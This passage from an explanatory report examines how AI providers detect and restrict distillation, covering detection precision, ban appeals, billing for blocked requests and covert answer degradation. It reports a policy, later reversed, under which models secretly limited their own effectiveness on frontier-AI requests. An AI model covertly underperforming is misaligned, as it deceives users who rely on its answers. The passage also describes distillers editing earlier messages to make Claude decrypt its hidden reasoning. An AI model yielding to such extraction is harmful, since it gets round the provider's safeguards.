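| Ban | Confirmed abuse | The customer's product stops working | Everything |

The provider can raise precision with a second automatic check before human review, without disturbing anyone. Suppose it checks the 3,090 flagged accounts for links to banned accounts and for known benchmark prompts, and this check retains 80% of the abusers and 5% of the legitimate customers. That leaves 72 abusers and 150 legitimate customers, a precision of 32%. Reviewing these 222 accounts takes 74 hours, compared with 1,030 hours for all 3,090. However, the two stages together catch 72% of abusers, compared with 90% for the first stage alone.

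Among the invented accounts, a reviewer should be able to clear C based on its age and benchmark prompts. A, which is copying a language model, shares a card with two banned accounts, so the reviewer can reasonably ask for verification. During verification, a cap of 5,000 requests a day would stretch A's 40,000-request job from one day to eight. The same cap would hurt B just as much if the reviewer applied it to B by mistake. For E, which is searching for a fooling image, the provider can refuse near-duplicate queries and keep answering the others.

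A provider can also withhold a valuable detail from everyone, so that it doesn't have to identify abusers. Preserved thinking is one such restriction. Claude's reasoning reaches API customers as encrypted blocks, and distillers had found that editing the earlier conversation could get Claude to decrypt and print them. The restriction covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026.

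Such a measure has no false positives in the usual sense, but it burdens legitimate customers as a group. Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier messages has legitimate uses. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, and some of them have had to change. *Differential privacy*, which here means adding controlled random noise to the model's outputs, also affects legitimate customers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) notes that stronger protection of this kind can make answers less accurate and less useful.

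Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes countering extraction without discouraging legitimate uses, including authorised distillation, as particularly challenging. Toner told the Senate that some measures could backfire by making US companies less competitive, and recommended measures, such as monitoring for misuse, that also help against other threats. A rule of the kind described here fits that advice because it can also reveal resale and stolen keys.

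### Anthropic's figures from October 2026

Anthropic reported on 12 October 2026 that harvested data had dropped by 90% to 99%, but according to The Straits Times, this figure covers only the number of reasoning tokens extracted. An operator who collects only final answers, as A does for most of its tasks, may be little affected.

The system that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning has a false positive rate of less than 0.1%, and Anthropic calls the system roughly as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons. That rate applies only to this system, so it is not evidence of how often a rule based on query volume, input diversity and grid-like probing would flag honest customers.

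If the 0.1% applies to requests, heavy users will still be wrongly blocked often. A coding agent that sends 500 requests in a session would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most agents would have none and a few would have many. An older Anthropic figure has a clear denominator. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reports that an earlier jailbreak classifier, tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would refuse 380,000 more, though not all of those refusals would be mistakes.

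A false alarm can now also cost the customer money. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic did not charge for the input of a request that a classifier blocked before any output (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Since 24 September, it has charged for some of these requests. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that the charge applies where Anthropic says the filter's error rate is below 0.1%.

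Charging for blocked requests makes repeated probing more expensive, which should matter to someone who tries 12,000 extraction techniques in a row, as one developer did according to Anthropic. It can also penalise an honest customer more than once for the same false alarm. Bricken and colleagues warn that resending a blocked request to the same model triggers the block again, so a customer whose software automatically retries failed requests could pay for every attempt. The provider could reduce this harm by billing identical retries once and refunding the charge after a successful appeal.

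Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, sometimes within two hours of a campaign's start, and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Giving up that much revenue suggests that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how often its detection is wrong. Clubic notes that the results come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long its defences will hold against new techniques. A fall in extraction from Claude could also mean that some distillers have moved to other providers.

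### Covert and visible measures

In their September advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts. The agencies want to reduce the value of the answers without alerting the operator. A visible block only prompts the operator's software to switch to another route, while an operator who doesn't notice the change keeps paying for poor training data.

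The advice differs for suspected and confirmed campaigns. For suspected campaigns, Help Net Security lists varying the answers, limiting the depth of reasoning, reaching correct information by different paths, making the style inconsistent, and sending the operator to a weaker model without notice. For confirmed ones, providers may alter the responses without notice. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the covert changes as meant for "high-confidence" malicious requests, but the advisory's own summary uses the word "suspected". The difference matters because, at the precision in the opening example, a provider that altered the answers of every flagged account would give worse answers to 33 honest customers for each abuser.

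Those customers may never learn why. If the provider secretly gave C a weaker model, C would publish wrong results about the model it thought it was testing. The agencies say that providers should tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when the model changes, but a provider may not know that a university group using an ordinary account is doing this kind of work.

Covert changes to answers may also fool legitimate customers rather than distillers. According to the advisory, the companies behind the campaigns have sophisticated systems for checking answer quality and detecting countermeasures. B's owner probably doesn't. A distiller might therefore notice a drop in quality and switch accounts, while B might keep sorting tickets badly for months.

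Secrecy also makes it harder for the provider to calibrate its thresholds. A customer who receives an error can complain, which helps the provider find a bad threshold, but one who receives a slightly worse answer will more likely blame the model. The provider therefore measures few false alarms, however many there are.

Anthropic faced a similar dispute in June 2026 over a different kind of request. According to the system card for its new Claude models, the models would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit their own effectiveness on them without notifying the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes a huge outcry. Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or return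 a reason for the refusal on the API. spokes-wiki's *Claude API* (2026), a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation, lists frontier model development among the refusal categories that customers can see.

The reversal did not concern traffic flagged as distillation. The block on attempts to extract Claude's reasoning was already visible when Fable 5 came out, and the API named the category in its refusal. The episode also does not show that Anthropic has ruled out covert measures against distillers.

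Anthropic's reason for choosing an invisible safeguard does apply more widely, though. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. Anthropic said an invisible one could be narrower and have very few false positives, which is an advantage for a provider in a hurry. But customers couldn't check the claim about false positives, and many objected even though Anthropic said few would be affected.

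For a rule based on traffic patterns, the case for covertly altering answers is weak until a person has confirmed the abuse, and then a ban is usually simpler. Altered answers might still be useful against an operator who replaces banned accounts within minutes, provided that nobody else's requests pass through the same account. With a reseller's account, the provider would be giving bad answers to customers who don't know they are part of a campaign.

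### Notice and appeal

A customer can only challenge a decision they know about, so the provider should send a notice that states the affected account, the restriction, the dates of the traffic in question and the general reason, such as "possible automated extraction". The notice should also explain how to appeal and what evidence would help. The provider doesn't need to reveal its thresholds. C could respond with its list of benchmark prompts and a letter from its university without knowing that the limit for grid fill is 0.5.

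A different reviewer should decide the appeal, and the account should keep a reduced service in the meantime unless the abuse is confirmed. Where possible, the provider should decide appeals from a linked group together, so that an operator with 5,000 accounts can't submit 5,000 appeals and wait for a careless reviewer. Any customer who says they were grouped by mistake needs a separate hearing.

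Anthropic publishes how many appeals it receives and how many succeed. The figures cover bans for every kind of violation, with no separate numbers for distillation.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

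The first row comes from Anthropic's transparency page in January (Anthropic, 2026), and the second from the same page in July (Anthropic, 2026). Bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Appeals may have succeeded more often because faster enforcement made more mistakes, reviewers became more lenient, or the mix of violations changed.

Both shares are calculated from banned accounts alone, so neither is a false positive rate, which would require a count of all legitimate accounts. They are more useful for estimating precision, the share of bans that were correct. If only the 42,000 successful appellants in 2026 were innocent, 0.4% of the bans were wrong. If customers who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, 10.6% were wrong, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true share is probably between the two, because an abuser with thousands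 of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal, while an honest customer may give up or miss the message.

A provider can narrow that range by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.
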